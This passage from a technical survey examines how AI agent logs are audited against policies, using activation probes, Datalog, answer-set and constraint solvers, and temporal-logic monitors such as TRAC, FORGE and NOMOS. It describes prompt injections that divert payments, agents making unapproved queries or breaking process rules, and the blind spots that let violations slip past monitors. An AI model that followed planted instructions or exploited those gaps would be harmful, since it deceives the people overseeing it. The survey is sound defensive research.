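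They interpret such results as evidence that activations reveal what a model "is actually doing". But GPT-4.1 wrote the nine sets of test dialogues, so the activations in the main tests apparently come from Mistral-7B processing another model's words. Gao (2026) gives a more general reason for caution in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. A model's activations are a fixed function of the text it receives, so they contain no information that is not already in the full text. A probe can still extract that information much more easily and with much less computation. GAVEL adds about 0.2 milliseconds to the 32 that Mistral-7B needs for each token, far less than a second large model would take to judge the conversation.

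The method also depends on access to the model's internals. Customers who use a commercial model usually receive only its text. An auditor with an old text log would have to run it through the same model again to recover the activations. The example texts work for any model, and Rozenfeld and colleagues used them with four, but the labeler has to be trained separately on each model's activations.

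All of these tests used dialogues, so they give no direct evidence about tool-using agents. The elements mostly concern what a model tells a person to do, and code can already read an agent's payments. Activations might be more useful for Rule B, which depends on whether a planted instruction caused the payment.

### Whether probes work in new settings

Gao tested probes on a problem close to Rule B. In AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, an agent receives a tool result with a planted instruction. The probe used the agent's activations just before its next action to predict whether the agent would carry out the attacker's goal. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and made ten attempts at each case.

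One probe reached an AUROC of 0.92, which is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gao then set a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5 percent of cases, and the probe caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. To be confident of staying within the limit, Gao had placed the threshold at the second-highest score among 100 safe calibration cases. A few safe cases with very high scores can raise the threshold above the scores of all the unsafe cases, even if the unsafe cases score higher on average.

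At a threshold meant to allow 10 percent false alarms, the main probe raised them on 18.7 percent of the test cases, and a version that also used text features raised them on 20 percent. This shows that a high AUROC is not enough to justify using a probe's output as a fact. It doesn't show that probes fail on agents in general, because the test covered one kind of attack and had two fewer unsafe cases than Gao had required in advance.

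Probes can also learn the wrong cue. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to detect malicious requests and got more than 98 percent accuracy on held-out examples from the same datasets. Simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well on those examples. On malicious requests from HarmBench, which was not used in training, the probes' accuracy fell to between 0 and 31 percent. When the researchers replaced the harmful content of malicious requests but kept the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread", the probes still classified most of them as malicious. A probe for approval could fail in the same way if it learned that approvals tend to be short and friendly, and so classified "Looks great, but hold off for now" as an approval.

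Other results are more encouraging. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognize situations where a mistake could seriously harm the user. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91 on real-world datasets not used in training, comparable to medium-sized language models used as monitors. The difference from Wang and colleagues' results may come partly from the measure used. If every score drops by the same amount on new data, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but accuracy at the old threshold can fall sharply. Auditors need a threshold that works, so they should reset it using labeled logs from their own organization.

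Updating the model hurts a probe's performance less than changing the data does. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to later models built from each one. The direction in activation space that separates safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC fell by at most 0.015 and sometimes rose. The probes also flagged 29 to 42 percent of a set of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, so they were still responding partly to alarming words.

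Two groups have tried to remove such misleading cues by restricting what the probe can use. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, limited deception probes to a few directions in activation space. A language model selected these directions by judging whether the most extreme examples along each one suggested deception in general. This closed 78 percent of the gap to the best achievable probe on one new dataset, but only 25 percent on another. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) obtained its directions by prompting a model to adopt harmful and harmless personas. The resulting probes generalized better across ten datasets than probes on raw activations.

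### Predicates that the model supplies

GAVEL needs example texts for every element. An auditor could avoid writing them by using a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns, without labels, to re-express a model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at any token. People or language models can then describe many of these features in words, such as "mentions of prizes", and the auditor could use those features as predicates.

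*GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) builds small Boolean rules from such features. It turns each feature into three yes-or-no values: whether the feature is active at the last token, at any token, or at two or more tokens. The second value is the same as an entry in GAVEL's presence vector when the window covers the whole text. *GateWatch* then uses labeled examples to pick the values whose frequency differs most between the two classes, and searches for a short formula that separates the classes. Unlike GAVEL's rules, which people write from a policy, these formulas come from data and may reflect accidents of the dataset, though a reader might notice when they do.

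Across 24 text-classification tasks, rules with an average of 3.8 features reached 80.5 percent accuracy, compared with 81.7 percent for a conventional classifier with access to 16,384 features and 83.8 percent for the best probe on raw activations. The rules had an advantage because they could draw on every layer and token, while the other two methods used only one layer at the last token. Under the same restriction, the rules scored 7.6 points below the 16,384-feature classifier. The Boolean form of the rules made almost no difference to accuracy, which stayed within about 0.1 points when Spanioli and David gave the selected features to more flexible classifiers.

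The short rules beat the 16,384-feature classifier by 2.6 points on average on 13 tasks where the answer depends on which concepts appear in the text, such as spam detection. They trailed it by 5.6 points on 11 tasks that involve relations between sentences or concepts, such as judging whether one sentence paraphrases another. "Approves the payment" belongs in the second group because it depends on how the manager's reply relates to the agent's request.

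The autoencoder may also have no feature for approval, because it learns whatever features help it reconstruct the activations rather than concepts chosen in advance. Even when a suitable feature seems to exist, a language model has usually written its description, and Spanioli and David warn that these descriptions are sometimes vague or wrong.

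## Rules over the facts in a log

Once a threshold has made every fact true or false, the rule engine can use ordinary logic to reach a verdict. Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases, is a convenient notation for this. A Datalog program consists of facts and rules, and the engine applies the rules until they produce no new facts. On a finite log, this process always ends and gives the same result every time.

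### Rules A and B in Datalog

At a threshold of 0.5, the five-step log supplies four facts. The name inv1 stands for the invoice.

```
payment(5, inv1, 14000).
approves(3, inv1).
contains_instruction(1).
departs_from_task(5).
```

Code can read the payment from the tool call, while the other three facts come from the labeler. The step numbers also give the engine a relation before(M, P), which holds when step M comes earlier than step P. The two policies then become three rules:

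```
approved(P)   :- payment(P, I, Amount), approves(M, I), before(M, P).
violates_A(P) :- payment(P, I, Amount), Amount > 10000, not approved(P).
violates_B(P) :- payment(P, I, Amount), contains_instruction(D),
                 before(D, P), departs_from_task(P).
```

The sign ":-" means "if" and each comma means "and". Capitalized names are variables, which the engine fills in from the facts.

For the first rule, the payment fact sets P to 5, I to inv1 and Amount to 14,000. The approval fact sets M to 3, and step 3 comes before step 5, so the engine adds approved(5). It has to derive all approvals before it uses the second rule, because that rule depends on an approval being absent (logicians call this ordering stratified negation). The payment exceeds $10,000, but "not approved(5)" is false, so the engine does not derive violates_A(5). For the third rule, it finds an instruction at step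 1 and a later payment that departs from the task, so it derives violates_B(5).

The witness for that verdict is the derivation itself, with the origin of each fact:

```
violates_B(5)
    payment(5, inv1, 14000)     tool call
    contains_instruction(1)     labeler, 0.6
    before(1, 5)                step numbers
    departs_from_task(5)        labeler, 0.6
```

A reviewer can see which two facts depend on the labeler's judgment. Facts can also refer to particular items, so approval of inv1 does not authorize payment of another invoice. GAVEL's presence vector could not represent this distinction.

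### When a fact is missing

At a threshold of 0.75, the labeler's three facts disappear, so "not approved(5)" becomes true and the second rule produces violates_A(5).

Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false, which is called the closed-world assumption. This works well for an airline's table of flights, where a flight missing from the table does not exist, but a labeler's output is much less complete. The engine returns the same result whether the manager refused, never replied, or replied in words that the labeler scored at 0.7. In the last case, the engine flags the agent because the labeler omitted a fact. In Rule B, an omission has the opposite effect, because without contains_instruction(1) the engine derives nothing and does not flag the agent.

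The witness for this kind of accusation is also weaker. It contains the payment and the amount, but no step can show that an approval is missing, so a reviewer would have to search the log for one. An auditor could help by reporting the message that came closest to counting as an approval, which here is step 3 at 0.7. When a message almost counts as an approval, the auditor could also send the payment to a person instead of reporting a violation.

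A live monitor can recover from such a mistake more easily than an audit can. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE (first circulated as PCAS), a monitor that checks an agent's actions against Datalog rules before they take effect. In one test, a team of agents reviewed drug side effects, and a rule required approval in the current session before an agent could query a US Food and Drug Administration database. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials. When FORGE was running, it blocked 40 attempts, and the agents obtained approval, tried again and still reached the right answer in all 15 trials. If FORGE had overlooked a real approval, the agent could have requested another, but an auditor who reads the log later can't give the agent a second attempt.

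### Which message influenced which action

The relation before(1, 5) says only that the agent read the invoice before it paid. FORGE records something closer to influence. It builds a graph in which each event, such as a message, tool call or tool result, has links to the events that went into it. Recursive rules, which refer to themselves, can then follow the links:

```
tainted(E) :- untrusted_input(E).
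tainted(E) :- depends_on(E, F), tainted(F).
```

In the running example, the invoice at step 1 is untrusted input. The agent's request at step 2 depends on the invoice, the manager's reply depends on the request, and so on up to the payment, so the engine marks the payment as tainted. The second rule is recursive, so it works for a chain of any length. Without recursion, the author would need a separate rule for each length.

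FORGE links each message a model writes to every message in the history the model received, so the links show possible rather than actual influence. Once the agent has read the invoice, everything it does afterwards is tainted, including legitimate payments. A rule that forbade all tainted payments would stop the accounts department from paying invoices.

Palumbo and colleagues measured the downside of such a rule on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, with an agent running on GPT-4o. In every configuration below, the benchmark repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results.

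| Rules | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| No consequential action after reading untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Check where each action's details came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The rules in the last row check whether the user requested this kind of action, and whether its destination appears in the user's request or in trusted records. For Rule B, the accounts department could similarly use code to check whether the payee's bank account is in the company's supplier register, instead of relying on the learned fact departs_from_task(5), which scored only 0.6. This would catch a diverted payment, but not an inflated invoice from a real supplier.

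Most of the facts in these tests are exact, such as tool names, arguments and links between events, but a FORGE rule can also call a language model. In one demonstration, a rule stops a personal assistant from sending colleagues replies that reveal why its owner is unavailable. A language model checks each draft and outputs yes or no, which the engine uses like any other fact. The rule blocked a draft that mentioned doctor's appointments and a family dinner, then allowed one that gave only the free and busy times. Palumbo and colleagues give no error rate for this check and describe its reliability against an adversary as an open problem.

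Palumbo and colleagues also ran one true audit, on finished logs from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers and are scored mainly on the final state of a database. They searched 1,368 logs of retail agents that had run without FORGE for breaches of two rules that the benchmark doesn't score directly. In 17 trials the agent looked up products before authenticating the customer, and 13 of these trials had received full marks. A check on outcomes could not have found these violations, because the agent broke a rule about the process but still left the database in the right state.

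### Answer sets and constraint solvers

Answer set programming (ASP) looks much like Datalog but allows rules that depend on each other's negation. A program may then have several consistent sets of conclusions, called answer sets. If it is unclear whether the manager's reply was an approval, an auditor could represent both readings this way and see which verdicts hold under both.

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) uses ASP for a simpler purpose, to decide whether to admit a third-party tool and whether an agent may use it for a particular task. An example rule rejects any tool that can both run shell commands and access the network. The facts come from the tool's description, its system calls, trial runs in a controlled environment, and its source code. Programs can extract the facts from the last three sources, but someone has to interpret the description, which its author may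 have written to mislead.

The test of ToolGuardian used 16 tools, half of them malicious variants of real ones. With all the evidence except source code, ToolGuardian rejected six of the eight malicious tools and none of the harmless ones. Adding facts from the source code led it to reject seven malicious tools, but also two harmless ones. It rejected the harmless ones because its rules treat certain capabilities as suspicious, and powerful administrative tools share many of these with malware.

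ASP made no difference to the accuracy of ToolGuardian's decisions about particular uses of a tool. The ASP rules, a hand-written Python program and a language model with the policy in its prompt all decided all 20 test scenarios correctly. Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect scores mainly show that the three versions implement the same policy. The content of the rules mattered much more. Removing the rules about combinations of actions made the Python version wrongly allow four multi-step workflows, such as one that reads sensitive data and then sends something outside. Without its explicit rules, the language model fell to 75 percent accuracy, although it still received the same facts.

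A third approach translates the log and the policy into constraints and gives them to a solver. On a finite log, Rule A requires that if step 5 pays more than $10,000, then step 1, 2, 3 or 4 approved the payment. At a threshold of 0.75, none of those steps counts as an approval. The solver therefore finds a contradiction and returns an "unsatisfiable core", a subset of the statements that can't all be true. Here the core would contain the payment, its amount, and the claims that each of the four earlier steps was not an approval. This handles a missing fact better than the Datalog witness does, because a reviewer can see the claim about step 3 and dispute it.

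*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to check agents against the written instructions of their "skills", which are packages of tools and guidance. In the paper's main example, an agent processes video for a self-driving car. One skill estimates the camera's motion, and another uses the estimate to pick out moving objects. The policy requires the estimate to be validated before any other skill uses it, but the agent validates only the final output, which passes. A search for any "validate" event would miss this violation, so the monitor has to match what was validated with what was used. VIGIL's policies also use operators for the order of events, which the next section covers.

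VIGIL takes its facts from recorded tool calls, which it converts into events with named arguments and outputs. On 152 labeled runs, it caught 95.8 percent of the violations, and 89.6 percent of the runs it flagged had real violations. These scores are stronger evidence for auditing than most results on monitors, which measure how agents perform when their actions are blocked. But the scores apply to whole runs, so they combine errors in reading the log with errors in the rules. VIGIL also found 34 confirmed violations in 216 runs of published skills, including one caused by a defect in NVIDIA's specifications that the company acknowledged. All of these results assume that the record of tool calls is complete, but it omits, for example, computation inside a script that the agent runs.

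Li and colleagues list PCAS among monitors that lack the memory to follow earlier events and particular artifacts. This does not fit FORGE as Palumbo and colleagues now describe it. In one of its case studies, a coding agent cannot publish its work until a security scan run after its recent edits has covered them all. This rule is nearly the same as the one for the motion estimate. For policies like these, the choice of policy language probably affects the witness an auditor gets back more than it affects which rules the auditor can express.

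### Whose words count as evidence

If the agent had written "The manager has approved this payment" without asking the manager, a labeler that reads the whole log might still have recorded an approval. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) prevents this by turning a written policy into a program that allows or blocks each tool call. The program takes facts only from real tool results and the user's turns, never from the agent's claims. In the running example, the manager's reply would count if it arrived as the result of a messaging tool, but the agent's summary of that reply would not.

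The restriction protects against an agent that lies or misremembers, but not against false statements from outside. An invoice with "Approved by finance" printed at the bottom also reaches the agent as a tool result. The predicate therefore needs to specify who gave the approval. In FORGE's personal-assistant case study, a rule about sharing project data with a client accepts a vice president's approval only if it is the output of a dedicated approval tool, so no wording in a message can satisfy the rule.

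A message's role label is not enough to identify its sender. Palumbo and colleagues warn that simulators, wrapper programs and other agents can send messages under the same role, so a rule that requires a "user" message may accept the wrong one. A rule that accepted approval from any source other than the acting agent would have passed the malicious code change METR investigated, because other agents had approved it.

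### Where the rules come from

People can write the rules by hand. Palumbo and colleagues turned the airline policy in τ²-bench into several dozen Datalog rules on topics such as cancellation, baggage and compensation. With these rules enforced, average task success across three models rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent. Translating a policy by hand takes time and has to be repeated for each new one, so several groups have a language model do it.

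Translating English into formal rules is unreliable without checks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and identified specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of translations from English into PDDL, a language for planning problems, had the right meaning. Datalog rules may be easier or harder to get right. The reviewers rate the certainty of most of the field's main claims as very low.

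Yu and colleagues give examples of these errors. Their language model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could get past it. Another rule required the customer's confirmation before the agent could even look up a flight's status. Other rules referred to arguments that a tool does not have, so they could not work as intended.

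NOMOS finds such defects with ordinary code. It compares each candidate rule with the list of available tools and their arguments, and checks whether a rule blocks the action that would satisfy it. It also extracts the rules several times and drops those that appear too rarely. The structural checks repaired or rejected 37 percent of the candidates for the airline policy and 13 percent for the retail policy. They were still needed with a larger model, because six of the 91 candidates from a frontier model used an argument that the tool lacks.

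With the final rules in place, the share of state-changing calls that broke the airline policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent. For the retail policy, it fell from 30.8 to 6.9 percent. Yu and colleagues counted violations against their own reference version of the policy, so these figures don't measure whether that version includes everything the airline wanted.

Rules can also change after deployment. In *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), a language model looks at cases the current rules got wrong and proposes adding, deleting, rewriting, splitting or merging rules. A program then rejects any set in which two rules could give opposite decisions on the same event. For example, "refuse unapproved payments above $10,000" and "allow payments to known suppliers" conflict on a large unapproved payment to a known supplier. FORGE would accept both rules and refuse the payment. VEPA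 also counts how many earlier correct decisions each edit would reverse, and a new rule takes effect only after enough cases support it.

VEPA's labeler is a language model that fills in fixed fields, such as the recipient and how sensitive the data is. It writes "unknown" when the event doesn't contain enough information to answer, so a missing fact isn't recorded as a false one. On three safety benchmarks, VEPA had a higher F1 score, which combines precision and the share of violations caught, than guardrails that leave the decision to a language model. That comparison includes only the events that VEPA's active rules could decide. Neither the guarantee against conflicting rules nor Alamdari and colleagues' proof covers labeling errors.

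The auditor needs to store each version of the rules with the dates on which it applied, because the rules can change. If the company adds a rule in June, an audit of May's logs should not report violations of it.

### How to check the rules

Ravindran and Deochake warn that "determinism is not the same as correctness". A wrong rule gives the same wrong verdict every time. For instance, the Datalog version of Rule A would let the agent pay inv1 twice on a single approval, or pay the $14,000 without approval by splitting it into two payments of $7,000. For future work, Ravindran and Deochake suggest several tests, including rule coverage, mutation testing and scenarios written by independent authors.

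A rule-coverage test checks that every rule fires on at least one test log. The five-step log fails this test at a threshold of 0.5, because violates_A never fires. A mutation test changes a rule and checks whether any test verdict changes. Changing 10000 to 20000 in Rule A would not change the five-step log's verdict at that threshold, so the test set needs another log, perhaps one with an unapproved payment of $15,000. Neither method would reveal the double payment unless someone had thought to include one in the test set. Both methods also rely on a person to specify the correct verdicts.

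Coverage can also mean how much of the written policy the rules capture. Palumbo and colleagues split the policy into numbered requirements and check that each has at least one rule and that each rule names its requirement. A language model then describes each rule in English without seeing the original text, and the system compares the description with the requirement. These checks can expose a requirement that the rules omit or distort, but not one that the organization never wrote down.

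Yu and colleagues also test their rules by replaying them over recorded runs and looking for rules that would have blocked calls in runs that completed the task. During development, this exposed a rule that refused 95.9 percent of such calls. No rule in the final sets reached their warning threshold of 90 percent, although one reached 83.3 percent on a tool with only six calls. They call the result a screen, not a certificate. The test is better at finding rules that are too strict than rules that are too lax, because a successful run may contain violations that nobody noticed.

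Palumbo and colleagues found that rules can agree perfectly with a judge on old logs and still be wrong. They had a language model translate the airline policy into rules five times and revised each version until it agreed with an LLM judge on every recorded decision. On three new tasks, with five trials of each, the five versions succeeded in 67 to 100 percent of trials. Most failures occurred when the rules blocked cancellations that the policy allows. The faulty versions required an accepted reason for every cancellation, or a confirmation in the customer's latest message, whereas the original policy requires a reason only when the customer relies on travel insurance. The old logs contained only three attempts to cancel, all of them violations, so a rule that refused every cancellation would also have agreed with the judge. The translator and the judge also used the same underlying model,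 and if both had misread the policy in the same way, the comparison would not have revealed the error.

Sometimes the policy itself permits the harm. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, NOMOS blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attacked runs the agent sent an injected payment to someone already in the user's account history. The policy allows payments to known payees, so the gate applied it correctly.

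A policy can also have two reasonable readings. The airline must get the customer's confirmation before it changes a booking, but the policy doesn't make clear whether one confirmation can cover several changes. Yu and colleagues report a 66.3 percent violation rate for the unprotected agent, assuming that each change needs its own confirmation. If one confirmation can cover several changes, the rate for the same agent is 36.8 percent. Palumbo and colleagues' airline rules accept a confirmation from anywhere in the customer's earlier messages, for any reservation. An auditor using those rules would clear some of the calls that an auditor using the stricter reading would report as violations, even if both had the same correct facts.

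## Rules about the order of events

The Datalog version of Rule A needs the relation before(M, P) to require that the approval come before the payment. Linear temporal logic (LTL) has order built into its operators. It can also express requirements about future actions, such as "if the agent receives a valid invoice, it must eventually pay it". *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) points out that FORGE's Datalog policies can require an earlier event but not a follow-up action. This limits a live monitor more than an audit, because a Datalog rule can search a finished log for an invoice with no later payment.

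### Operators and verdicts

LTL describes a run as a sequence of steps, each with the set of predicates that are true at that step. A labeler's output has this same form. Formulas combine predicates with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), → (implies) and four operators for time.

| Formula | Name | It holds at a step if |
|---|---|---|
| ○φ | next | φ holds at the next step |
| ◇φ | eventually | φ holds at this step or a later one |
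| □φ | always | φ holds at this step and every later one |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that |

The duty to pay invoices becomes □(receive → ◇pay). For Rule A, let "pay" mean a payment above $10,000 and "approve" mean a human approval:

□¬pay ∨ (¬pay U approve)

A rule requiring approval for large payments is satisfied if the agent never makes a large payment, or if it makes none until someone approves. The second condition alone would be too strict because "until" requires the approval to arrive eventually, so an agent that never asked for approval and never paid anything would violate that condition.

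An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite sequence, but a log is finite, so the verdict depends on how the log could continue. The verdict is "violated" if every continuation makes the formula false, "satisfied" if every continuation makes it true, and "undecided" otherwise.

### Rule A, one step at a time

No program can try every continuation, so Alamdari and colleagues use a method called progression. After each step, it rewrites the formula into what the rest of the log must satisfy. If S is the set of predicates at the current step, the main rewriting rules are:

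prg(q, S) = true if q is in S, otherwise false

prg(○φ, S) = φ

prg(◇φ, S) = prg(φ, S) ∨ ◇φ

prg(□φ, S) = prg(φ, S) ∧ □φ

prg(φ U ψ, S) = prg(ψ, S) ∨ (prg(φ, S) ∧ (φ U ψ))

For "not", "and" and "or", progression rewrites each part separately.

At step 1 of the example log, neither "pay" nor "approve" holds. The first half of Rule A becomes true ∧ □¬pay, which simplifies to □¬pay. The second half becomes false ∨ (true ∧ (¬pay U approve)), which simplifies to ¬pay U approve. The formula is unchanged, so the verdict is undecided. Step 2 doesn't change the formula either.

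At a threshold of 0.5, the labeler detects an approval at step 3. The second half of the formula becomes true, which makes the whole formula true. At a threshold of 0.75, the labeler detects no approval, and the formula doesn't change until the payment at step 5. Then □¬pay becomes false ∧ □¬pay, which is false. The second half becomes false ∨ (false ∧ (¬pay U approve)), which is also false.

| Step | Remaining formula if step 3 is an approval | Remaining formula if it is not |
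|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Rule A, unchanged | Rule A, unchanged |
| 3 | true: satisfied | Rule A, unchanged |
| 4 | true | Rule A, unchanged |
| 5 | true | false: violated |

In the middle column, the verdict becomes final two steps before the agent pays anything. One approval permits every later payment, as it did in GAVEL's presence vector. The formula is therefore weaker than the rule the accounts department intended, under which each payment stays undecided until the agent makes it.

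A longer formula can demand a new approval after every payment. With φ W ψ as shorthand for □φ ∨ (φ U ψ), it is

(¬pay W approve) ∧ □(pay → ○(¬pay W approve)).

This rule still gives the wrong result if the manager approves two invoices in a row and the agent then pays both, because there is no new approval between the two payments. It also lets the agent pay one invoice on the approval of another, because LTL predicates have no arguments and "approve" therefore can't specify which invoice. Where the items are known in advance, an author can write a separate formula for each, as Alamdari and colleagues do for deliveries ("package2 should be delivered before package1"), but an accounts department doesn't know next month's invoices in advance.

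Tying an approval to its payment in general takes a first-order language, which has variables:

□ ∀i ∀x ((pay(i, x) ∧ x > 10000) → ◆approve(i))

Here i stands for any invoice, x for any amount, and ◆ means "at this step or an earlier one". A metric version adds time limits, so that an approval could expire after 30 days. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) includes such a rule for simulated logistics missions, which flags any launch without a clearance in the preceding 360 time units. An existing program, MonPoly, can check these rules. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues replayed public agent logs through it in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026).

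### The TRAC algorithm

Alamdari and colleagues build progression into an auditor called TRAC, for Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance. It does the same four things at each step:

1. The labeler reads the log so far and returns the set S of predicates that hold.
2. Progression rewrites the formula using S.
3. If the formula has changed, TRAC adds the step number, the input and output, S and the new formula to the witness.
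4. TRAC reports "violated" if the formula is now false, "satisfied" if it is true and "undecided" otherwise, together with the witness.

For the example log, the witness has only one entry at either threshold. At 0.5 the entry is step 3, where the formula became true, so the witness omits the payment that the approval released. At 0.75 the entry is step 5, and the witness omits the manager's reply, as the Datalog witness did.

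Conventional monitors usually compile a formula into an automaton, a machine with states and transitions. Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression because the remaining formula stays readable and because an auditor can add or remove a rule without recompiling.

If the labeler is perfect, no continuation of the log can overturn a "violated" or "satisfied" verdict. This soundness theorem holds for any LTL formula and any finite log. The proof relies on the fact that a sequence satisfies a formula from one step onward exactly when it satisfies, from the next step onward, the formula that progression produces.

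TRAC sometimes returns "undecided" when the outcome is already settled. Suppose one policy requires the agent to pay a certain invoice eventually and another forbids the payment. No log can satisfy both, but progression leaves the combined formula ◇pay ∧ □¬pay unchanged at every step without a payment, so the verdict stays undecided until the agent pays. Alamdari and colleagues cite earlier work describing such formulas as rare in practice. Contradictory policies may be more common in a large organization, and Xiao and colleagues search their rule library for them before checking any log.

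Once a formula becomes true or false, it never changes, so the basic algorithm finds only the first violation of a rule. A variant, TRAC with Reset, restores the original formula and empties the witness after every "violated" or "satisfied" verdict. An auditor can then count violations, and one labeling error no longer determines the verdict for the rest of the log.

Resetting can also create errors, even when every label is correct. In the example log, the approval at step 3 satisfies Rule A, so the variant restores the original formula. At step 5, the variant finds a payment with no approval since the reset and wrongly reports a violation. The auditor can avoid this by replacing "approve" with a predicate that stays true, such as "a manager has already approved this payment", which a labeler can supply if it reads the whole history. Both predicates then hold at step 5, and the rule for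 "until" makes the formula true immediately.

### Duties still open when the log ends

The rule □(receive → ◇pay) requires the agent to eventually pay every invoice it receives. No finite log can show that the rule was violated, because the agent might still pay later, or that it was satisfied, because another invoice might arrive and go unpaid. TRAC would therefore return "undecided" even for an agent that had ignored every invoice for a year.

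Audits need a version of the logic called finite-trace LTL, which treats the last step as the end of the run. *AgentLTL* uses it to score logs of tool calls. Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, keeps an unfulfilled duty pending while the agent runs and counts it as a failure when the session ends. This works for a customer-service conversation, which has a clear end, but not for a monthly extract from an accounts department, where an unpaid invoice would count as a failure even if it arrived on the last afternoon. A rule with a payment deadline would handle this better.

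ContrAgent writes its rules as contracts, each with an assumption about what the agent's surroundings must provide and a guarantee of what the agent must do in return. For the accounts department, the assumption might be that the payment system is working and the guarantee that the agent pays every approved invoice. If the system was down, an unpaid invoice does not violate the contract. The same contract can block a tool call during a run or check a recorded log afterwards. In one example, a contract requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42, so a $50 refund violates it even after an approval.

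ContrAgent computes all its predicates with code that checks tool names, arguments, counts and text patterns. Xiao and colleagues used 37 rules of this kind to audit 4,464 logs from τ²-bench. Agents running on Claude 3.7 succeeded on all four attempts at 25 to 60 percent of tasks, depending on the domain, when success was judged by the final state of the database. When an attempt also had to follow every rule, there were no tasks on which they succeeded all four times. Most of this drop could come from a single rule, which forbids a message to the customer and a tool call in the same turn. Agents broke it in 97 to 99 percent of the logs with a successful outcome. If an auditor reported only the overall result, this formatting habit would look like general disregard for policy.

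Rules about order can be stricter than their author intends. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested a checker with eight rules on agent logs that contained six types of fault. The checker caught every fault of four types and none of the other two. An extra rule that required a fixed sequence of tools caught all 50 faults in which the agent had used the wrong tool, but it also flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original rules had passed. In some of those runs, the agent may have done the steps in another acceptable order.

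### LLM judges against temporal monitors

The main evidence that rules about time need a separate rule engine comes from a comparison by Alamdari and colleagues. It used agent logs from the same three simulated environments as their labeling tests. The agents had 27 rules to follow in IPC-Trucks, four in TextWorld and five in ScienceWorld. One TextWorld rule allowed the agent to pick up the knife only if it cut something within the next four steps.

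Four kinds of auditor then examined the same logs:

- an LLM judge with the log and the rules in English
- an LLM judge with one to three examples of compliance and violation for each rule as well
- an LLM judge with those examples and the true predicates at every step
- TRAC with Reset, with a language model as the labeler

The judges had to go through the log and name every rule each action broke. Alamdari and colleagues calculated an F1 score for each auditor across 40 runs. TRAC had the highest scores in all three environments. Even with a small model as its labeler, it matched or beat the largest models used as judges, although the labelers got more than a fifth of the IPC-Trucks labels wrong. Giving the judges the true predicates did not reliably help.

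Alamdari and colleagues conclude that the judges struggled mainly with reasoning about patterns over time, rather than with recognizing individual facts. The prompt for the third kind of judge weakens this conclusion somewhat, because it allowed the judge to use the current action, past actions and the true predicates for the current step, but not those for earlier steps. TRAC carries the effect of earlier predicates forward in its formula, while the judge had to reconstruct those predicates from the actions.

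A larger problem is that the correct answers came from TRAC with Reset itself, run on perfect labels. TRAC with a perfect labeler would score 1 by definition, and TRAC with a language model can lose points only through wrong labels. The judges read the rules in English, while TRAC used formulas that the researchers had written by hand for TextWorld and ScienceWorld, so a judge could also lose points by following an English rule that differed from its formula.

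Resetting the formula after a violation can also make TRAC's reports differ from a person's reading of the rule. One ScienceWorld rule says that the agent must not look around twice in a row. If the agent looks around three times in a row, a person would probably report the second and third looks. If the formula is □(look → ○¬look), TRAC reports a violation at the second look and then restores the formula. It treats the third look as the first of a possible new pair and reports nothing, so a judge that flagged the third look would be marked as raising a false alarm.

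It is unclear how often such cases occurred, so the comparison is better evidence that the judges disagree with TRAC than that they misjudge agents. The size of the gap between TRAC and the judges is therefore uncertain, though a second experiment supports its direction. People who marked violations using the English rules, without seeing the formulas, could provide a fairer standard.

### How distance and number affect the judges

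For that experiment, Alamdari and colleagues generated artificial logs with lines such as "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer". Each line gives its facts directly, so labeling is trivial, and the details are random, so a model can't guess what comes next from experience. The judges only had to decide whether a whole log satisfied a rule, which avoids arguments about resets and about which step to blame. Half of the logs satisfied the rule.

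The simple rule, ◇(A ∧ ○◇B), required A to happen at some point and B to happen at a later step. The complex rule was a tree of 16 alternative sequences of events. The researchers varied the distance between events from 1 to 1,000 steps. On the simple rule, smaller models began to make more errors when the events were about 10 steps apart and did little better than guessing as the distance grew, while the largest models stayed accurate. On the complex rule, the largest models also got worse with distance.

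Progression works the same way however far apart A and B are. Once A has occurred, the formula simplifies to ◇B and stays that way until B occurs, whether on the next line or a thousand lines later.

Increasing the number of rules from 1 to 20 similarly lowered accuracy, again in smaller models first and in the largest models when the rules were complex. In the complex version, the distance between events also changed, from about 23 steps with one rule to 117 with five and 40 with 20, so some of the decline may be due to distance. Accuracy also fell when each line described more objects. Stating the rule more precisely or adding the LTL formula to the prompt did not reliably help.

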